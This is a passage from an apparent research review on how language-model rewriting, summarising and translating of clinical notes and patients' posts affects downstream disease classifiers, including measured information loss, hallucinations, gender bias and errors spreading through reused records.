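| Original transcript | 0.802 | 82% | 0.616 | 28% |
| Translation into English | – | – | 0.640 | 33% |
| One-sentence summary | 0.695 | 70% | 0.499 | 9% |
| Medium summary | 0.668 | 56% | 0.547 | 17% |
| Long summary | 0.702 | 60% | 0.647 | 30% |
| Storyboard | 0.694 | 72% | 0.662 | 41% |

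In English, classifiers did worse with every rewrite than with the original text, and the differences were statistically significant. Phelps and colleagues call the differences small because a classifier can still detect Alzheimer's from the rewritten text. That answers their question, which was whether the content of speech is enough without its wording. For screening, though, finding 60% of cases instead of 82% is a large drop.

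One likely reason is that Alzheimer's affects how people speak as well as what they say. In the original English transcripts, people with the disease used 1.10 pronouns for every noun, compared with 0.60 for the healthy group. In the one-sentence summaries, the figures were 0.16 and 0.13. The language model had named things that the speakers had not, which removed most of a useful sign of the disease. The team intended this, but a developer who asks a model to correct a patient's grammar could accidentally remove possible medical evidence, such as jumbled sentences in a post about confusion or a possible stroke.

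The Portuguese results are more encouraging for longer rewrites. Classifiers trained on long summaries or storyboards both beat those trained on the original transcripts, although translation alone accounts for about half of the storyboards' gain. But there were only 23 patients, so going from 28% to 41% means finding about three more of them. The significance tests cover only the variation between training runs on the same people, so they can't show that the result would hold for other patients.

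It is unclear why the Portuguese and English results disagree, because the two halves of the experiment differed in too many ways. GPT-4o rewrote the Portuguese stories, while a compressed version of Llama 3.3 rewrote the English transcripts because privacy rules prevented sharing them with outside companies. The Portuguese classifier also started from a much lower score, which left more room for improvement.

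### Posts about depression

Researchers were summarising social media posts for classifiers before ChatGPT. *DepressionNet* (2021) condensed the posting histories of 4,208 Twitter users to predict which of them were depressed. The summaries worked better than a user's first 20, last 20 or 20 random tweets. But users averaged more than 400 tweets each, so the summaries drew on far more material. A comparison with the full histories would have been more useful, but the experiment did not include one.

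Kim, Imieye and Yin (2025) ran a much larger and more recent test in *Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings*. For each Reddit post, GPT-5.5 described the writer's mental state in one or two sentences. A second model turned either the post or the description into 768 numbers, and three simple classifiers learned from those numbers.

The first task was to separate posts about mental health problems from ordinary Reddit posts, in a collection of about 101,000. Using the descriptions instead of the posts raised one classifier's accuracy from 83.8% to 88.6% and another's from 85.4% to 87.8%, while the third stayed at about 86%. All three improved at telling depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder apart, by roughly two to five percentage points. With this many posts, chance cannot plausibly explain the larger gains.

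Replacing the original posts with GPT-5.5's descriptions clearly helped here, probably because the descriptions could contain its diagnosis rather than because they were cleaner. The prompt asked GPT-5.5 to focus on "any signs of mental health conditions". When the researchers asked it directly whether a post was depressive, it scored 97% to 98%, about nine points higher than a simple classifier using its descriptions.

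The original posts were also at a disadvantage. The model that produced the numbers processes only the first 384 tokens by default, and the ordinary Reddit posts averaged more than 340 words, so it probably cut many of them short. The short descriptions would have fitted easily. When Kim and colleagues added counts of certain kinds of words, such as pronouns and emotional terms, to the numbers from the original posts, all three classifiers scored higher than they had with the descriptions. The posts therefore contained useful information that the numbers alone had not captured.

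For severity, however, training a classifier on the descriptions worked best. It scored 58% on 33,498 posts graded from minimal to severe depression, slightly better than training on other features and far better than asking the language model directly. A trained classifier can learn where this dataset's annotators drew the line between mild and moderate, whereas a language model given no examples has nothing to learn this from. So a language model that is very good at recognising the illness may still be worse than a trained classifier at grading its severity.

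### Does the original still matter when a summary is available?

Hossain, Ostermann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoPsyC* by removing one text at a time. They used 141 German interviews of about 90 minutes each, in which clinicians had rated inner conflicts, such as independence versus relying on others. Their classifiers, based on Llama 3.1, received a summary of the interview and could also look up passages in the full transcript. The team averaged its results over 100 runs.

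Removing the transcript lowered the F1 score (on a scale of 0 to 100) by 6 to 8 points across the four conflicts studied, while removing the summary lowered it by only 1 to 3. The summary mattered more before the team trained the models on labelled interviews, when removing it lowered the score by 8, 5 and 11 points on three conflicts but raised it by 2 on the fourth. This fits the theoretical result that preprocessing helps less as a classifier learns from more labelled examples.

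These interviews ran to about 20,000 words, so a summary gave the model an overview of a text too long to process at once. A short forum post doesn't need an overview, so a summary may add even less there. Mohamed and colleagues could have checked this by also training their classifiers on the rewrites alone.

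## What did experiments on rewritten hospital notes find?

A hospital note can run to thousands of words, with many abbreviations, and often repeats information because clinicians copy text from earlier notes. If a rewriter drops one mention of breathlessness, two others may remain. A patient's post on a health forum is often only a few dozen words long and mentions each symptom once, in everyday language. Experiments on hospital notes therefore probably underestimate how much a classifier's performance would drop if the same rewriter worked on posts.

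The experiments on hospital notes are still useful because they are far larger than the Arabic studies, and because most of them gave the classifier only the rewritten note, so it could not recover a lost fact from the original.

### Detecting heart failure from shorter notes

*DistillNote* (Oss Boll, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) tested how well three language models could detect heart failure from 64,734 admission notes or from summaries of them. The notes came from MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. The team made three kinds of summary. A one-step summary condensed the whole note at once. A structured summary had one sentence each on the main complaint, the medical history, the examination, and the social and family background. For the shortest kind, a model condensed those four sentences further.

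| Text | Average words | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full note | 412 | 0.938 | 0.849 |
| One-step summary | 262 | 0.927 | 0.820 |
| Structured summary | 195 | 0.921 | 0.805 |
| Condensed structured summary | 87 | 0.900 | 0.783 |

The scores are averages over the three models. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a classifier gives a higher risk score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The models ranked about 6% of these pairs of patients in the wrong order with full notes, and about 10% with the shortest summaries.

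AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, fell further than AUROC. It is roughly the average share of flagged patients who really have the disease, as a developer lowers the threshold to find more of them. Guessing would score about 0.22 here, because 22% of the patients had heart failure. AUPRC does not count the many healthy patients whom a classifier correctly leaves unflagged, so false alarms affect it more when a disease is uncommon.

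All three models did worse with every kind of summary than with the full note, and worse each time the text got shorter, so the overall decline is unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the last drop is less certain, because the paper reports one result for each model and text, and Phi-4 may have had a bad training run. Phi-4, the smallest model, fell from 0.941 with full notes to 0.873 with the shortest summaries, while the other two scored 0.917 and 0.911. Without Phi-4, the average falls from 0.937 to 0.914.

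The paper's abstract describes the shortest summaries as "about 20 times smaller" than the notes, but they were only about 5 times smaller, at 87 words compared with 412. The mistake may come from a ratio that the paper calls efficiency, which is the 79% cut in length divided by the 4.0% loss of AUROC, or 19.8.

The abstract also reports that the shortest summaries retained 97% of the original performance. This figure is for the best of the three models, and it is a share of the full score, including the 0.5 that guessing would earn. The average model kept about 91% of its advantage over guessing.

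Whether such a loss is acceptable depends on the measure as well as the use. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026), which tests a way of cutting text from patients' records, uses a limit of 0.05, though the researchers chose it after the fact. The shortest heart failure summaries would meet that limit on AUROC, with a loss of 0.038, but not on AUPRC, with a loss of 0.065.

### Why heart failure is an easy test

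A note can contain many signs of heart failure, such as breathlessness, swollen legs, a diuretic prescription, or "heart failure" in the medical history. A summary can lose several of these and still contain enough to identify the diagnosis. The researchers also made their admission notes by cutting the later sections off discharge summaries, so the clinicians who described the patient's arrival often knew the diagnosis when they wrote. That probably made the diagnosis easier to recover from the remaining text.

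One instruction told the model to mention ongoing medication in the medical history only if it had recently changed. The structured summary could therefore omit a diuretic that a patient had taken for years, and the shortest summary, which was made from the structured one, could not include it either. The instruction is sensible for a doctor who wants a quick overview, but it can leave out long-standing prescriptions, which are good evidence of chronic disease.

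These results may not apply to a label that depends on a single detail, such as whether a patient's diarrhoea is a side effect of a laxative.

### Judges and doctors did not fully predict which summaries worked

Oss Boll and colleagues also used a language model as a judge (an "LLM judge") to compare each summary with its source and score it from 1 to 5. The shortest summaries scored best for avoiding fabrication (3.92, compared with 3.75 for the one-step summaries and 3.70 for the structured ones) but were the worst for detecting heart failure.

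A shorter summary has less room for both invented and true facts. A developer who chose a rewriter by its hallucination score alone would have picked the one whose summaries were least useful to the classifier.

The judge's relevance score, meant to reflect how much important information a summary kept, did better. One-step summaries correctly scored highest, at 4.19. But the shortest summaries scored slightly higher (3.99) than the structured ones (3.96), although the structured ones predicted heart failure better.

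Two doctors compared pairs of summaries for 18 notes. They preferred the one-step summary to the shortest one in nine of 12 comparisons, for relevance and for usefulness in making decisions. This preference agrees with the classifiers' results but could easily be due to chance. On fabrication, the doctors preferred each summary in six comparisons. With so few comparisons, the study can't show how well doctors predict which summaries a classifier can use.

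### A paraphrase that lost two-fifths of the facts

Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, come closer to addressing what happens when a label depends on details. They had three small models (Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5, with seven or eight billion parameters each) rewrite 4.6 million notes from MIMIC. The prompt asked for a paraphrase in "high-quality English language" and did not ask the models to shorten the notes.

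The models rewrote each note both as a whole and in chunks of about 150 words. The team then trained the same kind of classifier on either the original or the rewritten notes, and tested each classifier on the kind of text it was trained on. They repeated each experiment five times.

| Task and measure | Original notes | Rewritten whole | Rewritten in chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital (AUROC) | 0.87 | 0.86–0.88 | 0.87–0.88 |
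| Readmission within 30 days (AUROC) | 0.63 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.62–0.65 |
| Diagnosis and procedure codes (micro-F1) | 0.56 | 0.45–0.52 | 0.52–0.55 |

The ranges cover the three rewriters, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Rewriting the notes made almost no difference to how well death could be predicted. The readmission result is weaker evidence that rewriting does no harm, because the 95% confidence interval for the original notes runs from 0.57 to 0.69, so the experiment could have missed a loss of several points. The fourth task was sorting patients into 369 billing groups. Accuracy stayed near 31% with text from Llama and Mistral but fell by 1.5 to 2 points with text from Qwen.

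Performance fell most on medical coding, where the classifier had to choose from nearly 8,000 ICD-10 codes, the standard hospital codes for diagnoses and procedures. A patient can have many codes, and a single phrase, such as a mention of an old fracture or a drug allergy, may justify one. The score, pooled across all codes and patients, fell by 4 to 11 points when the models rewrote whole notes.

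Liu and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 to split 25 notes and their rewrites into single checkable statements (atomic facts), and compared them. Llama's rewrites of whole notes kept 59% of the facts, and Mistral's kept 81%. In the five notes longer than 2,000 words, Llama kept 31%. About 10% of the statements in Llama's rewrites and 3% of those in Mistral's had no support in the original notes.

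Llama apparently left out about two-fifths of what the notes contained, though the sample was small and another language model did the checking. A classifier trained on Llama's rewrites still predicted death as well as before (first row of the table), so a good score on a broad outcome is poor evidence that a rewriter keeps the facts.

Some of the errors in the rewrites would matter to any reader. One rewrite gave a patient's breathing rate as 142 per minute, but 142 was the blood pressure. Another stated that the patient had received iron for anaemia, when the note mentioned only a test. A third described a tobacco user as a non-smoker. One of the researchers, who has a background in medical informatics, reviewed examples like these and found that most came from misreading the context.

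### Why short pieces are closer to patients' posts

Rewriting the notes in chunks recovered much of the loss. The coding score came within 1.5 to 4.5 points of the original, and on the five long notes, Llama kept 79% of the facts instead of 31%. But chunking also slightly increased unsupported content. The share of statements supported by the original fell from 90% to 87% for Llama and from 96% to 94% for Mistral. A model given only part of a note may guess at something that another part explains.

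A typical forum post is shorter than one chunk, so the results for chunks are more relevant to patients' text. They suggest that a model rewriting a post would avoid the severe losses seen with longer text, as well as guesses caused by a missing part of the same document. But Llama still lost a fifth of the facts when it worked on 150 words at a time.

Larger models may do better, though the study gives little evidence either way. Two somewhat larger models, Gemma 2 and Mixtral, produced similar results to the original three. The team did not use any leading commercial model to rewrite the notes.

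Liu and colleagues also checked whether rewriting made predictions less fair to patients of different ages, sexes or ethnicities. They found no significant difference in fairness for predictions of death or readmission, but rewriting had barely affected accuracy on those tasks. Coding, where many details disappeared, would have been a harder test.

### Cleaning up neurology notes

The most favourable result comes from Hier, Carrithers and colleagues (2025), in *Standardizing Physician Notes Improves Accuracy of Clinical Concept Extraction Without Information Loss*. They used GPT-4o to standardise 1,618 notes from a neurology clinic in Chicago. In an average note, it expanded about 13 abbreviations, corrected three spelling mistakes and five grammatical ones, and replaced three informal expressions with standard terms. For example, it replaced "upgoing toe" with "Babinski sign", the standard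 term for a reflex that can indicate damage to the brain or spinal cord.

The team then ran doc2hpo on the original and rewritten notes. This program searches text for terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of signs and symptoms. Its F1 score rose from 0.40 on the original notes to 0.61 on the rewritten ones. Recall, the share of the correct terms it found, rose only from 0.61 to 0.68, so most of the improvement came from fewer wrong matches.

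The gain makes sense because doc2hpo matches strings of letters and does not interpret what a clinician meant, so it misses any term outside its vocabulary. Rewriting put the notes into words that the program could recognise, which made the information more usable without adding any.

But the F1 score probably overstates the benefit, because GPT-4 also prepared the list of correct terms, with some expert review. If a doctor wrote "heart attack", GPT-4 could change it to "myocardial infarction" in the standardised note and also put "myocardial infarction" on the list, so the program would get credit for matching GPT-4's vocabulary. "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mental status, and if GPT-4 misread it the same way both times, the mistake would be scored as correct.

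Hier and colleagues also reviewed 100 randomly chosen pairs of notes by hand and found no hallucinations and no significant loss of information. This is encouraging, but finding no errors in 100 notes does not mean that there are none in 1,618. If 3% of the notes had contained an error, a random sample of 100 would have missed all of them about one time in 20:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048

The review can therefore rule out an error rate above about 3%, or nearly 50 of the 1,618 notes, with 95% confidence. This limit assumes the reviewers noticed every error, and people easily overlook omissions when they have no list of facts to check. The evidence does not support the claim "Without Information Loss", which also appears in the full title of the journal version, *Preprocessing of Physician Notes by LLMs Improves Clinical Concept Extraction* (Obafemi-Ajayi, Hier and colleagues, 2025).

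I still expect standardising to be safer than summarising, because the prompt asked GPT-4o to reorganise and correct the notes, not to select from them. The most likely danger is that the model expands an abbreviation into the wrong term. Patients use fewer abbreviations than neurologists, so standardising their posts has less benefit.

### How much do spelling mistakes matter?

Developers often justify rewriting clinical notes on the grounds that the originals are messy. In *Assessing the Impact of the Quality of Textual Data on Feature Representation*, Sarwar, Jimeno Yepes and Cavedon (2025) measured how much messy text harms a classifier. They took notes from the first 24 hours of intensive care for 35,774 patients in MIMIC-III, deliberately damaged 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the words, and trained several kinds of classifier to predict which patients would die.

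Most classifiers performed well when fewer than 10% of the words had errors and worse at 10% and above, though the researchers described even that fall in AUROC as not substantial.

The researchers also had the language model Mixtral correct notes from Australian aged care homes, in which about 7.5% of the words had errors. Mixtral corrected roughly half of the errors, which changed the AUROC for predicting falls and depression by only 0.002 to 0.004. The homes' owner did not allow the team to publish detailed results, so readers can't check how the change varied between classifiers.

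Mixtral made mistakes when the team used it to count errors. It reported the misspelling "angly" in one note where the word was "angry", and "refuced" in another where the word was "refused".

The 10% threshold applies only to misspellings and missing spaces, the only errors deliberately added in the study. A reader can still work out the meaning of text with these errors. None of them turned a symptom into its opposite or added a disease, so the study doesn't show that a classifier can tolerate a rewriter that gets 10% of the facts wrong, and if anything it weakens the case for refinement.

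Misspellings may matter more in short posts than in hospital notes. A patient in intensive care accumulates many notes in a day, so a word that one nurse misspells probably appears correctly elsewhere. In a post of 40 words, four misspellings could include the only mention of the main symptom. A patient may also misspell a drug's name so badly that nothing like it appeared in a small classifier's training data, so correcting it could help.

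### Adding rewritten notes to the training data

Rewritten text can be useful even when it is a poor replacement for the original. In *Rephrasing Electronic Health Records for Pretraining Clinical Language Models*, Liu and Nguyen (2024) had four small models rewrite a sample of hospital discharge summaries, then pretrained a version of BERT on the originals and the rewrites together. In pretraining, a model learns general patterns of language before it is trained on labelled examples.

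After further training, the new model classified whether one medical statement followed from another with 84.5% to 84.8% accuracy, depending on the rewriting prompt. ClinicalBERT, an earlier model trained on a much larger set of real notes, scored 81.4% when the same team tested it, although its developers had reported 82.7%. The new model was better at recognising medical terms by about one point or less.

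Errors about individual patients probably do less harm at this stage. If a rewrite gives a patient the wrong breathing rate, the model can still learn how clinicians write about breathing. Liu and Nguyen acknowledged that they had not measured hallucinations or changes in meaning. Their 2026 study with Soni partly addressed this.

In the later study, the team also added Mistral's rewrites to the original labelled notes used to train an ICD-10 coding classifier, then tested it only on original notes. Its overall score rose slightly, from 0.564 to 0.570. On 391 rare codes that each appeared only ten times in the data, the score nearly tripled, from 0.036 to 0.104, but was still very low.

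Unlike the paired inputs in the Arabic studies, these rewrites served only as extra training examples, and the classifier made its predictions from the patient's real note. A hallucination could therefore cause the classifier to learn something slightly wrong, but it could not add a false symptom to a new patient's record. The experiment did not test whether repeating the original notes with rare codes, which would have taken less computation, would have helped as much.

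### Different summaries of the same psychiatric stay

Developers have to shorten documents that are too long for a small classifier. In *Aspect-Oriented Summarization for Psychiatric Short-Term Readmission Prediction*, Yoon, Ren and colleagues (2025) used discharge notes from four American hospitals to try to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Many of the notes were about 10,000 tokens long.

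A small model, Mistral 7B, summarised each note using three different prompts. The first was a plain request for a paragraph about the hospital stay. The second was a list of risk factors that psychiatric experts considered important, such as mood, substance use and family situation, with a question about which were present. The third was a request for a short timeline of major events.

The fairest comparison uses a simple classifier based on word counts, because it could read notes of any length. The table gives its AUROC.

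| Hospital | Notes | Full note | Plain summary | Risk factors | Timeline | All three summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts General | 12,842 | 0.592 | 0.608 | 0.557 | 0.610 | 0.623 |
| McLean | 8,559 | 0.577 | 0.578 | 0.542 | 0.567 | 0.585 |
| Brigham and Women's | 1,448 | 0.542 | 0.560 | 0.531 | 0.553 | 0.552 |
| Faulkner | 1,129 | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.512 | 0.529 | 0.565 |

All these scores are low because readmission is very hard to predict from a discharge note. At the two largest hospitals, the three summaries together did better than the full note, perhaps because they removed words that had little to do with readmission. At Faulkner, the smallest hospital, the full note scored higher than every summary, but the test set had only 242 notes from Faulkner, so chance could easily explain that result.

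The summaries also let Yoon and colleagues use a stronger classifier, a medical version of BERT that could process each summary but not the full notes. Averaging its predictions from the three summaries gave a score of 0.667 at Massachusetts General, compared with 0.592 for word counts from the full note. This method also outperformed word counts from the full note at every other hospital except Faulkner.

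Surprisingly, the risk-factor summaries did worst with word counts at all four hospitals and with BERT at three, even though experts had chosen the factors for their relevance to readmission. One possible reason is that the list didn't specifically cover previous admissions, which a timeline would normally include. Another is that a fixed list makes different patients' summaries sound alike. The researchers did not test either explanation.

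A rewriting prompt for a particular classifier can tell the model what the text is for and list the facts an expert considers important, but that list can leave out the facts most useful to the classifier. The only way to know whether it does is to compare the classifier's results on the rewritten text with those on the original. Some newer systems instead train the rewriter on the classifier's results.

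### When rewriting helps and when it costs

Rewriting seems most worthwhile when the downstream program can't use the original well, for example because it matches only standard terms, has a strict length limit, or has too few examples of a label to learn from. When a capable classifier can read the whole text and has thousands of labelled examples, as in the heart failure and coding experiments, replacing the text mostly removes evidence. It brings little benefit in return, because a rewrite cannot add information about the patient.

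The best reason to rewrite a patient's post is the shortage of labelled examples, since a post usually fits within a small classifier's length limit and a moderate number of spelling mistakes may not matter much. To address that shortage, the coding experiment suggests it is safer to add rewritten posts to the training data than to replace the originals, and to give the classifier only the original post when a new patient writes in. Neither of the Arabic studies reports testing this design.

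The choice also depends on the label. Sorting complaints into broad specialties is probably more like predicting heart failure, because several symptoms often point to the same department. Judging severity may be more like coding, because whether chest pain is urgent can depend on a few words about when it started or whether it spreads to the arm, and those words may appear only once.

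## Which information is lost first, and does the loss grow when text is reused?

Rewriting removes some kinds of detail more often than others, and it removes more from some patients' records than from others. The loss can also grow when a clinic stores the rewritten text and another model rewrites it, because the second rewrite cannot restore deleted details and may repeat invented ones.

### What AI scribes leave out most often

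In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) gave seven commercial scribes the same eight recorded consultations, in which actors played both doctor and patient, and compared every note with the transcript. Omissions made up 84% of the errors. The scribes most often left out psychosocial context, normal findings and symptoms the patient had reported. More than half of the scribes omitted details of this sort, such as stress at work or a patient's fear of dementia or cancer.

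This ranking counts omissions, so it doesn't show how likely a particular detail is to be omitted. Patients probably talk about symptoms more than anything else, so symptoms could rank near the top even if scribes omitted every kind of detail at the same rate. That explanation works less well for worries and stress, which take up less of most consultations. The result for psychosocial context also agrees with the earlier finding that models capture personal and emotional information poorly.

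Four doctors rated the severity of each error from 1 to 5. Only 5% of omissions scored 4 or more, compared with 19% of hallucinations. But omissions were so common that they still accounted for 60% of the errors in that range.

The scribes made the fewest errors on a consultation about headaches (median zero) and among the most on one about a rash (median five). The doctor gave a clear diagnosis and plan for the headaches but was unsure about the rash. Eight consultations are too few to prove that the doctor's uncertainty caused the difference. If it did, patients' posts would be hard to rewrite, because people usually post when they don't know what is wrong.

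Each scribe also wrote notes of similar length whatever the consultation, even though the headache consultation lasted about five minutes and one about diarrhoea lasted about eleven. A rewriter that behaves this way has to compress the longest posts most. However, Draper and colleagues did not find that longer notes contained fewer errors, so a higher length limit may not be enough to prevent omissions.

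Some facts are missing from a scribe's note because the scribe never received them. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) describes an audit of notes that a language model drafted from recordings of 3,000 real American primary-care visits. About 32% of the missing facts were visual or physical, such as examination findings and vital signs, which people often don't say aloud. This problem doesn't arise with a written post, because the rewriter receives everything the patient wrote.

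Scribes can also drop facts that any doctor would consider essential. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues examined, the doctor was prescribing a drug and the patient answered a question about allergies, but the note did not mention allergies. In another, the doctor told the patient that the working diagnosis was gastroenteritis, but the note contained no diagnosis.

### Losses that depend on the language or the patient

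A Polish doctor rarely needs to write that a patient is a girl, because the grammar shows it. "Pacjentka" is a female patient and "pacjent" is a male one, and past-tense verbs and adjectives change to match. Both nouns become "patient" in English.

In *Balancing Natural Language Processing Accuracy and Normalisation in Extracting Medical Insights*, Tworek, Bargieł and colleagues (2025) used a language model to translate the hospital summaries of 1,679 Polish children with allergies into English, then had two small models extract details from both versions. Llama 3 identified the child's sex correctly in 98% of the Polish texts and 94% of the English ones. Google's Gemma was correct in 95% of the Polish texts and 92% of the English ones.

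These drops are small and easy to miss. The researchers checked 210 of the translations by hand and understandably judged them to be of very high quality, since "patient" is a correct translation of both Polish words. A missing fact can also lead to an invented one. In one case, a model found no mention of the patient's sex and filled in "F", on the grounds that this was common for a 13-year-old.

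The same translation made drug names easier to find because Polish drug names, unlike English ones, change their endings. On the study's scale from 0 to 1, Gemma's score for drug names rose from 0.61 to 0.74 and Llama 3's from 0.86 to 0.89. Whether translation helps therefore depends on which facts the downstream program needs. Arabic also marks gender in many verbs and adjectives, so a pipeline that translated Arabic posts into English could lose the patient's sex in the same way.

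Losses can differ even between patients whose texts are identical except for gender. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took social workers' descriptions of 617 older people in London and made a copy of each with the person's gender swapped. Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths.

Llama 3's summaries showed no difference between men and women on any measure. Gemma's summaries used about 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health for men than for women. They described men as "unable" to do something 373 times and women 276 times. In one pair of summaries, the man's listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "subsequent health complications".

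A single pair of summaries proves little because Gemma's wording varies from run to run, but the totals come from 3,702 summaries for each gender. Gemma was leaving out women's conditions, not inventing men's. Rickman searched the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 invented diagnoses across all four models. A classifier trained on Gemma's summaries would therefore have weaker evidence of illness for women, which is another way a rewriter's errors can be non-random.

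The result for Llama 3 is mildly reassuring, since a version of Llama 3 also rewrote the Arabic posts. But Rickman tested English notes by social workers, and such findings may not carry over to other models or texts. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gives the same warning. Its experiments used hundreds of simulated mental health patients and varied both the model that answered and the model that evaluated the answers.

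Evidence about age is less direct because it comes from summaries of scientific papers, not patients' own writing. *LLMs Do Not See Age* (2025) reports that models preserved age information unevenly when they summarised research on children, adults and older people.

### Does style carry medical information?

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had three models polish Reddit stories, research abstracts and several other kinds of writing. The models mostly kept the content, with 87% of the rewrites scoring above 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. But variation in the complexity of the writing shrank by 21% to 50%, and clues to the writers' personal traits became weaker.

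The prompt has some effect on how many of these clues models preserve. In *Secret Keepers* (2024), an earlier experiment of this kind, models preserved more when asked to correct syntax and grammar than when asked to rephrase the text, although the difference was only borderline significant.

None of these texts were medical, so they can't show how much a disease classifier would lose. The experiment on Alzheimer's disease described earlier is more relevant because the wording itself was a symptom. For a rash or a sore knee, spelling and tone may be of very little use to a classifier.

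Style can also mislead a model, which is a reason to remove it. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues tested this in a 2025 conference paper, *The Medium is the Message*, using 61 questions from simulated cancer patients and 147 health posts from Reddit. They made nine changes that were not meant to affect the medical content. Some were mechanical, such as typos, extra spaces or all capitals. Others used Llama 3 to make the patient sound unsure or more expressive, or to swap or remove the patient's gender. Four language models then answered the messages.

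The models changed their advice about managing the problem at home more often when the message's style or formatting was edited than when they answered the original message again. The increase ranged from 5 percentage points for capitals to 13 for expressive language. On average, these edits also made the models about 4 points more likely to wrongly recommend self-management to someone who needed more care. Extra spaces led to about 7% more errors for women than for men.

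The experiment did not test whether refinement helps, because it included neither refined messages nor classifiers trained on them. Refinement might help, since it leaves fewer typos and a typo shouldn't affect medical advice. But a rewriter has to read the untidy message first, so the same typos and tone might influence what it keeps.

The experiment also doesn't show that tone is medically irrelevant. Gourabathina and colleagues changed the tone while trying to keep the illness the same, so tone could not be a sign of illness in their data. In real posts, a frightened or confused tone might go with a more serious problem. Some of the changes may also have altered the medical content, since a patient who "possibly" has chest pain has reported something different from one who has chest pain. The researchers present their results as evidence that the models are brittle, and they don't claim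 that any particular change will reliably push advice in one direction.

Style may affect human readers less than it affects language models, while summaries may affect them more. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, asked 36 medical students and four language models to make treatment decisions about the same cases. Changes in gender and style affected the models more than the students. But the students recommended fewer tests and referrals, and more self-management, when they read a summary instead of the original case description. They also agreed with one another least often when reading summaries.

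The cause of the loss is hard to identify because the summaries came from simulated interviews. One AI agent played a doctor and questioned another playing the patient, who answered only what the doctor asked. GPT-4 then rewrote the patient's answers in the third person, with instructions to change nothing else. Facts could have disappeared because the simulated doctor never asked about them. Even so, many real systems also interview patients by chat and pass on a summary, and a reader of that summary might underestimate how much care the patient needs.

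### How a "possible" diagnosis spreads through a record

A stored rewrite can become the source text for the next model. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, November 2026), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, tested what happens when a record already contains a rewriter's mistake, using the hospital records of 300 patients from MIMIC-III. There seems to be no comparable experiment on patients' posts.

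For each record, the team chose a diagnosis that did not appear in it. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, reworded one passage without changing its meaning to make a control version. The same model then added the diagnosis to the reworded passage as possible or not yet excluded. A second model, the reader, summarised the hospital stay from each version. The team counted the diagnosis as having spread if it appeared in the summary of the altered record but not in the summary of the control.

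The main reader, Google's Gemma-4-26B, repeated the added diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when that diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. The difference was not statistically significant. Rates for five other readers ranged from 6% to 31% for related diagnoses and from 3% to 24% for unrelated ones.

Standard quality scores did not reveal the problem. Liu and colleagues compared summaries of altered and control records on measures such as overlap with the doctor's own summary and accuracy as rated by a language model. Two of 70 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, fewer than the three or four expected by chance. One extra phrase in a long summary has almost no effect on a score for the whole document.

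The readers mostly followed the prompt's instructions to add no diagnoses and keep any hedging, and they almost never turned a possible diagnosis into a confirmed one. Their summaries were faithful to the altered record, so comparing the two would not reveal the error. Someone would have to check the text from before the first model changed it.

Models that summarise more accurately may even spread more of the errors already in a record. Of the six models, the two whose summaries of the original records were rated most accurate repeated the added diagnoses most often, and the one rated least accurate repeated them least. A model that picks up more of what is in a record will also pick up more of its mistakes, although six models are too few to establish a pattern.

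Shorter additions also seemed to spread less. When Nvidia's Nemotron wrote the additions instead of Qwen, the main reader repeated only 10% of the related diagnoses and 8% of the unrelated ones. Nemotron typically added five or six words, while Qwen added about 16. Additions of similar length spread at similar rates, whichever model wrote them.

A doctor on the team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries, and the results are a reason to treat the main figures with some caution. The doctor judged only 14 of the 24 added diagnoses to be truly unsupported. Most of the others were reasonable given the rest of the record, perhaps because the team had searched for each disease by its official name and a list of synonyms and could have missed other wording. Seven of the 14 unsupported diagnoses still reached the summary, and the doctor thought five of those would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a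 change in treatment. These numbers cannot be used to estimate how often unsupported diagnoses spread, because the team deliberately chose equal numbers of pairs with and without spread.

A patient's post might be more vulnerable than a hospital record. If a rewriter added "possible irritable bowel syndrome" to the post about the 65-year-old mother and the clinic stored only that version, there would be no other notes to contradict it.

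### Do AI summaries make later summaries worse?

Liu and colleagues also tested AI summaries without deliberate mistakes. Qwen summarised the earlier notes at various points in each patient's stay, and the team inserted these summaries into the record until they made up 5% to 50% of it. For comparison, other versions contained the same amount of copied human text or boilerplate.

The AI summaries made later summaries slightly worse, and the effect grew as they filled more of the record. When they made up half of it, the main reader model's accuracy rating was about 0.4 points lower, on a scale from 1 to 5, than with copied text or boilerplate. That drop is only about half the variation in summary quality between runs. But overlap with the doctor's own summary fell for all seven reader models tested, so the effect is unlikely to be specific to one model.

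The problem was the content of the AI summaries, not their wording. When Qwen reworded the copied human notes but kept their content, the later summaries were about as good as those made with the copied notes themselves. With the AI summaries, the later summaries became longer and included more statements absent from the doctor's version. The AI summaries may have caused this by repeating minor details, which made them look important.

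Those extra statements were not necessarily false. The team checked each statement against a doctor's summary rather than the full record, so a true detail that the doctor had left out counted as unsupported. The share of statements that contradicted the doctor's summary barely changed. The experiment mainly shows a drift away from what doctors consider worth including. It covers only one round of reuse, so it can't show whether the drift continues as more AI summaries accumulate.

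### What happens when models learn from their own output

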